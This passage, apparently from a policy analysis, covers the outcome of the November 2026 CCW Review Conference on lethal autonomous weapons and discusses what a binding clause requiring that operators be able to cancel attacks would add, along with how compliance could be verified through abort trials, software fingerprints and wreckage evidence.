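The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

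The compromise was a two-year mandate for the expert group. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations refused the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". According to Anews, the group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could include a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

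The new mandate goes further than the last one, which called only for elements. But any binding protocol would still need the consent of the governments that had just refused to negotiate one. Under a mandate to "develop" the text, those governments can work on it for two more years without accepting that it will become law.

A month earlier, 163 states had supported a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and can decide by vote. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. The resolution creates no legal duty, and some of its supporters may want a non-binding instrument. Their number is not directly comparable with the 100 or so states in Geneva because the General Assembly has 193 members.

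The vote suggests that supporters could instead negotiate through the General Assembly, or on their own as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. No single government could block either process, but South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums. The United States, Russia and Israel would probably not join the resulting treaty. It could still influence what their allies buy, but it would not oblige those three countries to install off switches.

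### What a binding clause would add

Article 57 already obliges people to cancel an unlawful attack as far as feasible, but an operator can do very little to cancel an attack by a weapon that takes no commands. A binding clause modelled on Ireland's proposal would also require that operators have the ability to cancel. A state could then no longer defend a strike just by showing that its operator did everything the weapon allowed; it would also have to justify fielding that weapon.

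The clause would also give military lawyers a specific requirement to check. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. At present, a lawyer who reviews a drone without a receiver has to decide from general principles whether the law requires a way to recall it, and lawyers in different countries may reach different answers. With a specific rule, the lawyer could ask the engineers to demonstrate that the drone can be recalled.

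A clause based on one of the looser versions would lose much of this benefit. A binding rule with the "and/or" wording would require a built-in mechanism in weapons that nobody can deactivate, but it would not help the refugees in the truck. Making the American clause on intervention binding would help more, because a state would at least have to explain why a stop was not feasible.

Even a strong protocol would bind only the states that join it. The CCW's amended mine protocol, for example, still has 22 fewer parties than the convention.

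### How anyone could check

The December draft has no provision for inspections. It requires states to investigate incidents through internal mechanisms and encourages them to exchange legal-review practices. The chair's summary of the adopted elements does not mention verification. France's delegate, speaking through an interpreter, counted "verification measures" among those elements but did not describe any.

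Inspectors cannot check whether an intervention is "timely" without a time limit, and no single limit suits every weapon. A protocol could instead require each state to declare, for every type of weapon, how many seconds before impact a person can still stop it, and inspectors would then test whether the declaration is accurate.

Suppose a state declares that operators can abort a certain munition until 3 seconds before impact. Inspectors pick munitions at random from a depot, replace the warheads with dummies and send each an abort command 3 seconds before impact. If 59 independent trials all succeed, the inspectors can claim with 95% confidence that the abort fails less than 5% of the time. The state loses at most 59 munitions, which is affordable for cheap drones but not for large missiles. The state would also refuse to let foreigners see how the link performs against a jammer, so the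 result would apply only to conditions without jamming.

The next software update could remove the abort function. Inspectors who read the source code could miss the change, because the drones in service may run different software. Türkiye has also said that nothing in the elements should require states to share source code or training data. Inspectors could instead record a digital fingerprint of the tested software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the software on drones in military units. This would not reveal how the program works. But a drone could be programmed to report the old fingerprint while running new software, so inspectors would have to read the memory chip themselves, which many governments would also refuse.

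Evidence from wreckage is easier to obtain. A missing receiver, like the missing antenna on the Molniya, would show that nobody could have called the drone off by radio. Finding a receiver would prove much less, because the crew may have switched it off before launch or the software may not have acted on its signals. To establish whether the drone could have been called off, investigators would need its record of the commands it received and the operator's record of those sent, and the state that launched the drone would hold at least one of these.

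The United States and India have suggested that governments exchange information about how they apply the rules. These exchanges would be voluntary, so a state with something to hide could decline to take part. They could still help governments that want to comply discover where their interpretations differ, for example if one counts a 90-minute timer as deactivation and another does not.
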